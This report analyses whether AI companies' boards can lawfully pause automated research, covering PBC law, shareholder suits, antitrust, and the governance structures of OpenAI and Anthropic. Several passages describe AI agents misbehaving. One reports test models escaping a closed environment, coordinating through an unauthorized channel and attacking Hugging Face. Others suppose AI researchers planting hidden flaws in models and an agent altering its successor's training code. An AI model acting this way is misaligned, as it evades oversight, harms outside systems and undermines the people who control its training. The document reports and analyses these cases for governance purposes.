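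Courts had said little about these provisions before July 2026, although nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs were publicly traded or planning to go public, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*. The first detailed ruling involved MPower, a PBC that lends to international students. It was about to break a loan covenant that required it to hold at least $17 million in cash. Two lenders offered money on terms that would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. They could convert their loans into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in MPower's last funding round. Shareholders with more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one.

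If MPower had been an ordinary corporation, its directors would have had to seek the best price reasonably available, because the deal handed over control. *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026) held that PBC directors do not have this duty, because it conflicts with the balancing that section 365(a) requires. The judge dismissed the case under section 365(b), although the deal would cut the other shareholders' stake from 74.5% to about 15%.

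The shareholders made the case easy by conceding that the three directors were independent and had not been grossly negligent, and by never alleging in their complaint that the committee had failed to balance the three interests. A better-prepared plaintiff might get further, and the Delaware Supreme Court could take a different view. But Cook left open a stricter form of review for deals that transfer control of a PBC. A research halt doesn't transfer control, so a board that paused would be in a stronger legal position than MPower's committee was.

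### Who can hold a PBC to its purpose

The people the public benefit is meant to help can't enforce it. Anthropic's charter refers to the long-term benefit of humanity, but under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. If Anthropic's board ignored a danger to the public, a member of the public could not sue it for failing to balance the required interests.

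Under section 367, shareholders can sue only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. OpenAI is unlisted and valued at $852 billion, so its shareholders would need about $17 billion of stock. Anthropic's shareholders would have needed about $19.3 billion before its listing, but now need $2 million, which is 24,097 shares at the offering price of $83.

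Anthropic's listing therefore made it much easier to sue the company for pausing or for refusing to pause. A foundation worried about automated research could buy $2 million of shares and claim that the board had neglected the public. Section 365(b) would apply to that claim as it would to an investor's claim over lost profits. An informed board with no conflict of interest would probably defeat both claims, so the PBC form permits a pause without requiring one.

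Some critics think this makes the form too weak to matter. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, quotes Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, who warned that if OpenAI became a PBC on the terms it proposed, it would lose its legally enforceable duty to put the public's interest ahead of profit. State attorneys general can enforce a nonprofit's mission, but they have no such role in enforcing an ordinary PBC's duty to balance profit with other interests. The law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon argued in 2021 that most purposes in large PBCs' charters were too vague to have much legal effect. A PBC can also give up its status with the approval of its board and a majority of shareholder votes. xAI, then a Nevada PBC, gave up its status in 2024.

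These criticisms are right about enforcement and are a good reason not to expect the PBC form to bring about a pause. They are weaker as evidence that investors could prevent one, because section 365 gives a board that already wants to pause the protection from lawsuits it needs. OpenAI eventually added a rule for safety decisions to its charter that is stricter than the statute requires.

### A suit over a one-year halt

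In a hypothetical case, a listed PBC's tests suggest that its AI researchers can plant hidden flaws in the models they help to train. The board halts automated research for a year, and over the following months the shares fall from $100 to $60. A pension fund with 50,000 shares decides to sue. Its stake is now worth $3 million, which meets the $2 million requirement. At $60 a share, 33,334 shares would be enough.

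The fund's lawyers would probably first ask for the company's minutes and other board papers, which Delaware law lets shareholders inspect if they have a proper purpose. The shareholders in *Drakes Landing* did not do this, and Cook declined to fill the gaps in their complaint.

The fund would then file a complaint. Its main claims might be that the directors gave shareholders' interests no real weight, never considered a shorter or narrower halt, and wasted the company's assets by leaving a valuable research system idle.

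The fund would first have to show that it has the right to bring these claims, and many suits end at this stage. The halt harmed the company as a whole, so the claims belong to the company, and the board normally decides whether the company should sue. To sue without the board's approval, the fund would have to give specific reasons why at least half the directors could not consider the matter fairly. A serious risk that they would have to pay damages is one such reason. But most Delaware companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, so the fund would need evidence of bad faith or a conflict of interest.

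If this suit continued, the directors would ask the judge to dismiss it under section 365(b). The fund would have to show that the section did not protect them.

A plaintiff would have trouble showing that the directors had a conflict of interest. Directors who owned shares lost money along with the other shareholders, and section 365(c) says that owning shares does not alone create a conflict in these decisions. A director with a large stake in a rival would be much easier to challenge, because the rival might have gained customers from the halt. The board could avoid this problem by leaving the decision to directors with no such investment.

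The board papers would largely determine whether the decision was informed. Greco and Guarnera advise PBC directors to record how they considered each of the three interests. A careful board's minutes might contain the test results, a cost estimate like the $15 billion to $34 billion calculated earlier for Anthropic, and the reasons for rejecting a three-month halt. The fund would have its best argument if the minutes described the danger to the public at length and never mentioned shareholders.

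That argument might still fail. Cook reasoned that a plaintiff who claims PBC directors were uninformed must address all three interests, and dismissed a complaint that discussed only the shareholders' money. A fund that has just lost 40% of its investment would naturally focus its complaint on money too.

The fund's weakest claim is waste. It would have to show that the company got essentially nothing in return for pausing. The board could answer that the pause gave the company time to find the flaws and reduced the risk of building them into its next model, while the company went on selling its existing products. The 40% fall would show what investors thought of the decision, but courts judge directors by what they knew when they decided.

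The judge would therefore probably dismiss the case. Even if the fund proved that the board had failed to balance the three interests, the directors would be unlikely to pay damages themselves. Under section 365(c), such a failure without a conflict of interest does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purpose of the charter's protection.

The suit might not shorten the halt either. The *Drakes Landing* plaintiffs filed their complaint on August 6, 2025. Cook refused to speed up the case and dismissed it on July 29, 2026. On that schedule, the one-year halt would be nearly over before the fund got a ruling. To restart the research sooner, the fund would have to persuade a judge early in the case that it was likely to win.

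An ordinary corporation's directors would probably win too, but they would need to be more careful about their reasons. Their minutes should explain how a halt could protect the company's long-term value. A claim that the company had misled investors about its willingness to pause would fall under securities law, and section 365 would not be a defense.

### The suit for ignoring danger

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to pause. Since *In re Caremark* (1996), Delaware courts have recognized a duty to oversee the company's major risks. Directors can breach it by making no real effort to set up a system for reporting these risks to them, or by deliberately ignoring the warnings it produces. Either way, the shareholder must show bad faith, which is much harder to prove than a mistake.

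A case involving the ice cream company Blue Bell made these claims more credible. In 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. The company recalled everything it sold, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its staff, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. A shareholder used board documents to argue that the directors had no system of their own for monitoring food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because food safety was "essential and mission critical" to the business, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors*. The court set a fairly modest minimum, which Jones Day's *Delaware Court Reinforces Directors Oversight* (2019) describes as a duty to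 try to put a reasonable system in place.

The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders argued that the board had no proper system for monitoring aircraft safety and then failed to treat the first crash as a warning. The judge let both claims proceed, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

*The Ungovernable Machine* argues that the safety of self-improving AI could be just as central to a company that depends on it. A board that let AI agents change their own training code without human approval, and never asked for reports about it, would look rather like Blue Bell's. But no court has accepted this argument. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided any oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). In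 *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Matera (2026) expects AI to change the evidence in these cases but not the bad-faith requirement.

Such a claim could fail, as a suit against the directors of the software company SolarWinds did. Hackers had used the company's updates to break into thousands of customers' systems, including those of federal agencies. The courts dismissed the suit in 2022 because the shareholders had not shown bad faith. Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for managing business risks poorly when nobody broke the law. The Stanford Law School article therefore predicts that SB 53 will strengthen claims against AI developers. A board that knew its company was ignoring the framework it had published under that law could not easily call this a business risk.

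The oversight duty still does not require a pause. Suppose the safety team reports twice that an AI agent has altered its successor's training code, and the board never discusses the reports. If an accident followed, the directors could face serious liability. If they had discussed the reports, ordered tighter controls and decided to continue, they would probably have met their duty even if the controls failed. Anthropic's directors have a particular reason to be careful, because the company has told investors that it failed to notice an acceleration in its research in time. If that happened again and the board had not asked for better reporting, a shareholder could argue that the board had ignored a warning.

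These suits also come too late to stop the harm, and any money the directors pay goes to the company, not to the victims. But a director could be personally liable for more in a suit over ignoring evidence of danger than in one over pausing to investigate it. The charter clauses that excuse carelessness do not cover bad faith, as The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) points out. In July 2025 an $8 billion oversight claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial, perhaps the first of its kind against a public company's directors, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. It settled on the second day.

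### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary corporations, so their boards cannot rely on section 365. Each also has controlling shareholders who can replace the directors, so those shareholders' wishes matter more than the threat of a lawsuit.

Meta is the clearest example. When the *McRitchie* plaintiff sued, Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of the company but had a majority of the votes, because most of his shares carried ten votes each. The board could lawfully halt research against his wishes, but he could then elect directors who would restart it. If he wanted the halt, other shareholders could not vote it down. They could sue, but it would be hard to claim that he had acted for private gain, since he would have lost money in proportion to his stake, as they had. Larry Page and Sergey Brin are in a similar position at Alphabet, where they together held just over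 half the votes in 2025. Directors at both companies could also plausibly say that a pause would protect the advertising business.

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Elon Musk controls most of its votes. In 2025 Texas wrote the business judgment rule into its statutes for companies that are publicly traded or opt in. To hold a director of such a company liable, a shareholder has to show that the director's breach of duty involved something like fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. Texas also lets these companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, which can be set as high as 3% of the shares, before suing on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, that minimum could be $30 billion of stock.

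These rules would protect SpaceX's directors if they paused, and also if they ignored a danger without knowingly breaking the law. Legal trouble would most likely involve Musk's other companies. If SpaceX halted its AI research and one of those companies took over the work, shareholders could argue that the halt was for Musk's benefit.

### Pausing together

Even if a board can lawfully pause alone, its company could break antitrust law by agreeing with rivals to pause, which is the only kind of pause Anthropic says it expects to make. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that courts could treat a joint pause this way. The terms that would make the pause credible, such as verification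 and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that an agreement existed. The companies might have more success if each signed a separate contract with an independent auditor, who would test their models and decide when they had to stop, but a court could still see a joint restriction on output. Courts might also reject safety as a defense, as the Supreme Court did in 1978 when engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Companies that lost such a case could owe three times the damage they had caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to. Felstead suggests that federal agencies issue guidance on safety agreements, or that Congress require developers to stop at specified thresholds, since companies obeying a law are not conspiring with each other.

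## OpenAI's 2025 conversion and the committee that can halt releases

Delaware law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation decide how much weight to give shareholders' profits, but on safety and security issues, OpenAI's charter allows its directors to consider only the company's mission. They therefore can't lawfully reject a pause just because it would cost shareholders money. A committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can also stop the company from releasing a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on both rules before OpenAI completed its recapitalization in October 2025. The rules clearly cover halting a release, but it is much less clear that they cover training, or an automated researcher that OpenAI uses and never sells.

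### Control before October 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary directly, so its board could have ordered any of the three kinds of pause. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. It warned investors that they might lose their entire investment or never see a return, and advised them to think of it as something like a donation.

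Profits above 100 times an investor's original stake would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Under this cap, if a $10 million investment had earned $3 billion, the investor could have kept about $1 billion and the nonprofit would have received the other $2 billion.

The nonprofit's board had full legal control of OpenAI but could not always exercise it in practice. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, and within five days it agreed to take him back because nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave. A board that ordered a pause could have faced the same threat.

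In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have kept some shares and run charitable projects in health care, education and science. After talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI changed the plan and said in a May 2025 letter to California that the nonprofit would stay in control (OpenAI, 2025).

### What investors gained

The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition of critics of the conversion.

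| Subject | Before October 2025 | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | no cap |
| Directors' duty in ordinary business | mission ahead of profit | balance the mission, shareholders' returns and the people affected |
| Directors' duty on safety and security | mission ahead of profit | mission only |
| Nonprofit's power | could direct any decision | appoints the company's board and has approval rights on safety and security |
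| AGI, once built | reserved for the nonprofit to govern | the company may sell it |

OpenAI had said in December 2024 that investors providing money on this scale needed ordinary shares. SoftBank had made half of its $40 billion investment conditional on the conversion. Ordinary shares are also much easier to list on a stock exchange than a capped right to profits.

Shareholders also gained some power over the board, though it would be hard to use against a pause. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds all of the company's Class N shares, which let it appoint every director and remove any of them. Other shareholders can remove a director only by a two-thirds vote, and can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12-month period.

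When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company's equity, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Removing a director over the Foundation's opposition would have required votes from holders of about 90% of the other shares. The company's board has nine members, so investors who opposed a pause could remove at most three in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

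However, the Foundation would also lose money in a pause. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that the Foundation's stake in OpenAI is now worth about $190 billion. If a one-year delay reduced OpenAI's value by 10.7%, as in the Anthropic example, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion.

The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this will make the Foundation favor speed. But a short pause would make little difference. To rise tenfold in 15 years, the price has to grow by 16.6% a year. If it stayed flat for one year, it would have to grow by 17.9% in each of the other 14.

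### The terms that bear on a pause

The California Attorney General (2025) set out the state's terms in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Five of its clauses matter most here.

Clause 2 gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors while it holds the Class N shares. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up those shares.

Clause 8 requires the company's charter to say that, "in respect of safety and security issues", directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. In the earlier example, an ordinary PBC's board could weigh shareholders' $40 billion gain from carrying on against the expected harm to other people, but OpenAI's board would have to ignore that gain.

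Clause 8 removes the simplest reason for refusing a pause, but a board that wanted to continue could probably find another in the mission, which can still bring money into the decision. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it needed to raise capital to accomplish its mission, and its 2018 Charter lists technical leadership as a principle. A director could argue that a pause would hurt humanity by leaving OpenAI short of money or letting a less careful company take the lead. The mission's wording doesn't settle that argument. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety because the mission does not explicitly mention it.

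Clause 9 gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. The company and the Foundation had to put this right into a separate contract and send a copy to the attorney general. The clause also refers to the SSC's existing authority to oversee and review safety and security practices in "model development and deployment".

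Clause 11 lets the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can require these measures even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow a release, so it doesn't have to show that the company broke its Preparedness Framework. The Foundation must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority.

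Clause 19 requires 21 days' notice to the attorney general before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move out of California. This gives the attorney general time to object or go to court, but no veto. OpenAI does not have to notify the attorney general when the SSC halts a release or considers a halt and decides against it.

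Delaware obtained nearly the same terms in a separate statement of no objection. The statement's rule on safety decisions matches clause 8 almost word for word, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power to halt releases. Delaware's main advantage is that its attorney general legally represents the people a Delaware nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity.

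### Could the committee stop training or automated research?

The company's own board can order all three kinds of pause. It is less clear which of them the SSC could impose on a company that wanted to continue.

Clause 11 of the memorandum explicitly allows the SSC to halt a release. The memorandum can be read either way on whether the SSC could also halt training. In favor of that power, training is a large part of the "model development" that the SSC oversees, and starting a training run that might produce a model at the Critical threshold looks like an action relating to safety and security, which would need the SSC's approval under clause 9.

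But the power to oversee something is weaker than the power to stop it, and halting a release seems to be the strongest measure available under clause 11. Under clause 9, the approval right should also be consistent with practice before the recapitalization. In September 2024, OpenAI described the SSC's powers as including the authority to delay a release until the committee's concerns were addressed. A company that wanted to keep training could rely on that history.

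The text less clearly covers a halt to research automation. If OpenAI kept an automated researcher for its own use, there would be no release to stop. The SSC would have a stronger argument that using the system inside the company counts as deployment, and that the system's design of new models counts as model development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already applies to models used internally, so the company could not easily claim that internal use has nothing to do with safety.

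The published terms don't specify who decides what counts as a safety and security issue. In *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, a 2025 interview by 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin said that if the SSC has full discretion over the definition, it could put almost any constraint on releases. The contract behind clause 9 may contain a definition, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract.

If the SSC told the company to switch off its automated researchers and the company refused, saying this was an ordinary research decision, the Foundation's board could settle the dispute by replacing the company's directors. But nine of that board's 11 members are also directors of the company. The other two would need four of those nine for a majority, and would in effect be asking them to overrule or dismiss themselves.

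In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had broken out of a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's 2026 report, about 1,200 agents communicated through a channel OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 took part in the attack. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that the company did not have to stop it. On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cybersecurity tests three days later.

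A release halt would not have prevented any of this, because OpenAI had not released the models. The decisions that mattered, about whether to continue testing, were safety and security decisions in any ordinary sense, so clause 8 should have applied to any that reached the board. Nobody has said publicly whether OpenAI told the SSC about the earlier warning signs, although the company later gave the committee oversight of its investigation. California's attorney general is also investigating the incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 assessment by critics. The attorney general's investigation might force OpenAI to say how it interprets these clauses.

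### Whether the committee would use its power

The SSC's members may be reluctant to stop the company even where they clearly have the power to. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that nine of the ten directors on the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board. Six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including the heads of Nubank and BNY, two banks that are OpenAI customers. These two had joined both boards in July, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connected their appointment with OpenAI's plans to go public.

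The conflict may reach the SSC itself. One of its members, Adam D'Angelo, runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that D'Angelo owns shares in Cerebras, which supplies OpenAI with computing capacity. A release halt could deprive Poe of a new model, and a long training halt could reduce what OpenAI buys from Cerebras.

OpenAI argues that shared directors keep the mission and commercial success moving together and avoid "fragmented governance". This arrangement does mean that the company will not fight the Foundation over a pause the shared directors want. But it also leaves the Foundation's board with hardly any members who are free of responsibility for the company's business and could press for a pause the others don't want. The memorandum deals with this mainly by requiring annual training on the directors' separate duties, which seems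 a weak remedy for a conflict over billions of dollars.

Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the SSC had any staff of its own. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer in the coalition, had told 80,000 Hours that leaving the job to four volunteer directors would be "a big failure mode". A few part-time directors can read a safety report on a finished model, but they would struggle to keep track of thousands of AI agents running experiments every day.

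The Foundation could staff the SSC without asking investors for anything. Clause 13 requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and technology it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. If the SSC asked for 20 engineers to inspect the company's automated research, cost alone would not be a good reason to refuse. If the SSC still has no staff, the more likely reason is that the Foundation hasn't insisted. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

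Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer in October 2025, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) concludes that all the leading AI companies end up resolving such tensions in favor of financial interests, whatever their legal structure. These judgments are a little too strong for the SSC. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no resistance. But a delayed release costs the company much less than a long halt to research, so this is fairly weak evidence that the company would accept such a halt.

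### What has changed since the September report

On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

Christiano is unusually worried about automated research for an OpenAI board member. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He thinks that fully automated research could produce more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in nearly a decade, and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to make the risk acceptable. He also lists "slowing development as necessary" among the safety measures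 a developer can take. If the rest of the Safety and Security Committee agreed, it could argue that its power to require safety measures includes slowing training, but one member can't make that decision alone.

Christiano's appointment also helped OpenAI meet a Delaware deadline, which required the Foundation to have at least two directors outside the company's board within a year. Christiano became the second, after Kolter. Under California's slightly different clause 14, "at least one current NFP director" besides the SSC's chair will serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, this required someone who was already a director in October 2025 to leave the company's board, and nobody had done so a year later. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, which is harsh about most of OpenAI's conduct, treats the appointment as meeting the requirement.

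OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress toward its mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026 and had not appeared when the coalition Not For Private Gain wrote in September. The coalition wanted the report to define "safety and security", list the occasions when the SSC had delayed a model, and state the SSC's staffing and funding. The memorandum requires none of these details, so OpenAI could comply with a much vaguer report.

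### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's Charter makes an older and more unusual promise, that OpenAI will stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter leaves the details to individual agreements but suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

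It is unclear whether the promise is legally binding. Clause 4 of the memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. The summary of the 80,000 Hours interview calls the promise binding, but Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement argues that it would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation. It is not in the certificate. The second view seems better, because publishing principles is a weaker commitment than agreeing that someone can sue over them. An attorney general could still use the Charter as evidence of what the mission requires.

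Even if OpenAI kept the promise and stopped its own project, AI development as a whole might not slow down, because its researchers and chips could speed up someone else's. OpenAI would also have to conclude that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy. Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, so he evidently did not expect OpenAI to be assisting a rival. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has said little publicly about how it now regards the promise, and asks the company to explain how it would carry the promise out.

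### Who can enforce the terms

The two attorneys general are the most important enforcers. California can take a dispute over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the state's consent. Either state could also sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting their duties, for example if the SSC allowed a dangerous release to protect the share price.

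As Not For Private Gain warned in May 2025, attorneys general supervise the nonprofit's board, so they lack authority over the company wherever the board does. If the SSC has no right to stop a training run, the states would have little basis for accusing it of failing to do so.

They may also lack the expertise to judge a technical decision. Clause 20 lets California hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice, so the state would have to pay for experts itself to examine an automated researcher. A court would be more willing to find that directors had considered the wrong interests than to decide for itself that research had become too dangerous.

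Shareholders who own at least 2% of the company can also sue on its behalf. Whitmer thinks such a suit has a better chance than usual because the rule about safety decisions is in the company's charter. But an investor with that much stock would rarely want to accuse OpenAI of caring too much about profit. An investor who sued because OpenAI had paused would face the same rule, which forbids the directors to consider the lost profit. The Foundation owns enough stock to sue, though it could more easily replace the directors.

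Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, sued to enforce its original purpose. In *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in a federal court in California in spring 2026, he accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying the charity he had supported. The case did not undo the recapitalization, and the Foundation and the company had the same structure in October as before the trial. For judging whether OpenAI could pause, the most useful result was Kolter and Taylor's sworn testimony about how the nonprofit oversees the company.

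### The example of Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, has had a similar guardian since Unilever bought it in 2000. The two companies set up an independent board with primary responsibility for Ben & Jerry's social mission, while Unilever kept primary responsibility for finances and operations.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied Palestinian territory. Unilever responded the next year by selling the Israeli business to a local company, which went on selling there. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued, but a federal judge refused to block the arrangement while the case continued, and the two sides settled. In December 2025 Magnum, the ice cream business that Unilever had just spun off, introduced term limits that forced out the Ben & Jerry's board's long-serving chair.

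Both arrangements give a guardian control over one kind of decision without saying exactly where that control ends. Unilever could call the sale a business matter, much as OpenAI's managers could call the use of an automated researcher a research matter. The guardian's decision may also not bind a partner with its own rights. Microsoft's license would let it continue some of OpenAI's work during a pause, as the Israeli company continued to sell the ice cream.

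The OpenAI Foundation has far more power than Ben & Jerry's independent board had, because it appoints the board of the company it oversees. The Ben & Jerry's board had no say over who ran Unilever, but most of its directors had no role at Unilever and were willing to fight it in court. If the Foundation sued OpenAI, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors would be suing a board on which they sit.

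### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI's listing, planned for 2027 or sooner, would not by itself end the Foundation's control. Under clause 7, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that can vote on directors. To make the shares more attractive to investors, the Foundation could agree to give up some of its rights, but only after giving California 21 days' notice. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N shares and the SSC's contract will survive the listing.

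A public listing might make the Foundation's rights harder to use, even if it left them intact. The Fletcher School points out that a listing would increase the pressure to make money for shareholders. Directors would see the market's reaction to a pause within minutes, and employees would see its effect on the value of their shares. If OpenAI sold new shares, the Foundation's stake would shrink, making it slightly easier for other shareholders to gather the two-thirds of votes needed to remove a director.

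On the other hand, a listing would make the rule on safety decisions easier to enforce. Anyone with $2 million of shares could sue on the company's behalf and argue that its directors had put profit ahead of the mission. OpenAI would also have to publish its material contracts with its prospectus. If those include the agreement on the SSC's approval right, outsiders could check whether that right covers training and automated research.

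## Anthropic's trust, founder shares and prospectus

At OpenAI, a committee of the controlling nonprofit can halt a release directly. Anthropic's nearest equivalent, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must act through the board. Its trustees elect four of the company's seven directors, and those four could order a halt to releases, training or automated research. Anthropic's seven co-founders control the election of the other three directors and hold the company's top executive jobs. Outside shareholders own far more of the stock than the founders do, but they cannot order a pause or vote one down.

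### Trustees without a stake

The Trust has five seats for people with no financial interest in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it was meant to give directors a reason to balance profit against the public benefit when a decision could affect people far beyond the company.

Anthropic's trust had four trustees when the company went public. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

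Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Terms last a year, and trustees can renew them without limit. This protects a trustee who favors a pause, because neither the founders nor the investors can decline to reappoint them.

The trustees' independence has a weak point, however, because a trustee can leave to work for Anthropic. The fifth seat fell vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became the company's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar as a trustee, but a trustee who hoped to work for Anthropic would have a reason to stay on good terms with the founders.

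Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. None of the four current trustees made their name in AI safety, which supports his view. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, did, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The current trustees could take advice from specialists, but they might still find it hard to contradict the founders about whether an automated researcher was safe.

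### What the Trust can do itself

The Trust's main power comes from a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove most of the directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They could not order staff to stop a training run they thought was too dangerous.

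The trustees can advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, and they help review the company's risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models. They can also speak publicly. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the Trust, and the company plans to publish such a report every year. These roles give the trustees information and influence, but no veto.

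Anthropic must also warn the Trust before it takes certain steps. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives two examples from the charter in force before the listing: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The post assumes that the warning is meant to let the Trust act through its directors. Neither example covers starting a training run or handing more research to AI, so the trustees would probably learn about those from risk reports or the directors.

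Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. The Trust can do so only if its directors cooperate, but they owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders and must make up their own minds.

### A majority that lasted weeks

The Trust gained its majority slowly. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trustees would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The board later grew to seven directors. In February 2026, according to Zinner, the Trust gained the right to choose four of them. It filled the fourth seat on April 14 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug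 company Novartis.

The Trust's directors soon lost their majority on the board, when another of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. On October 7, loops reported that the Trust had still not replaced him. His departure left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. One board seat was empty that summer, so the Trust's three directors made up half the board rather than a majority. If they had called for a pause and the other three directors had opposed it, Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a co-founder, could have decided the matter alone.

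This could happen again. Zinner reports that one of the Trust's four seats needs a further approval, so a dispute over that seat might leave it empty. If the new charter keeps the tie-break, the founders would benefit from the delay.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic tells investors that it has "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". It has had five classes of shares since the listing, only one of which the public can buy.

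| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | public investors, founders and others | one per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | yes |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | only on certain limited matters | no |
| F | a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | no |
| N | mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | none, unless the law requires one | yes |
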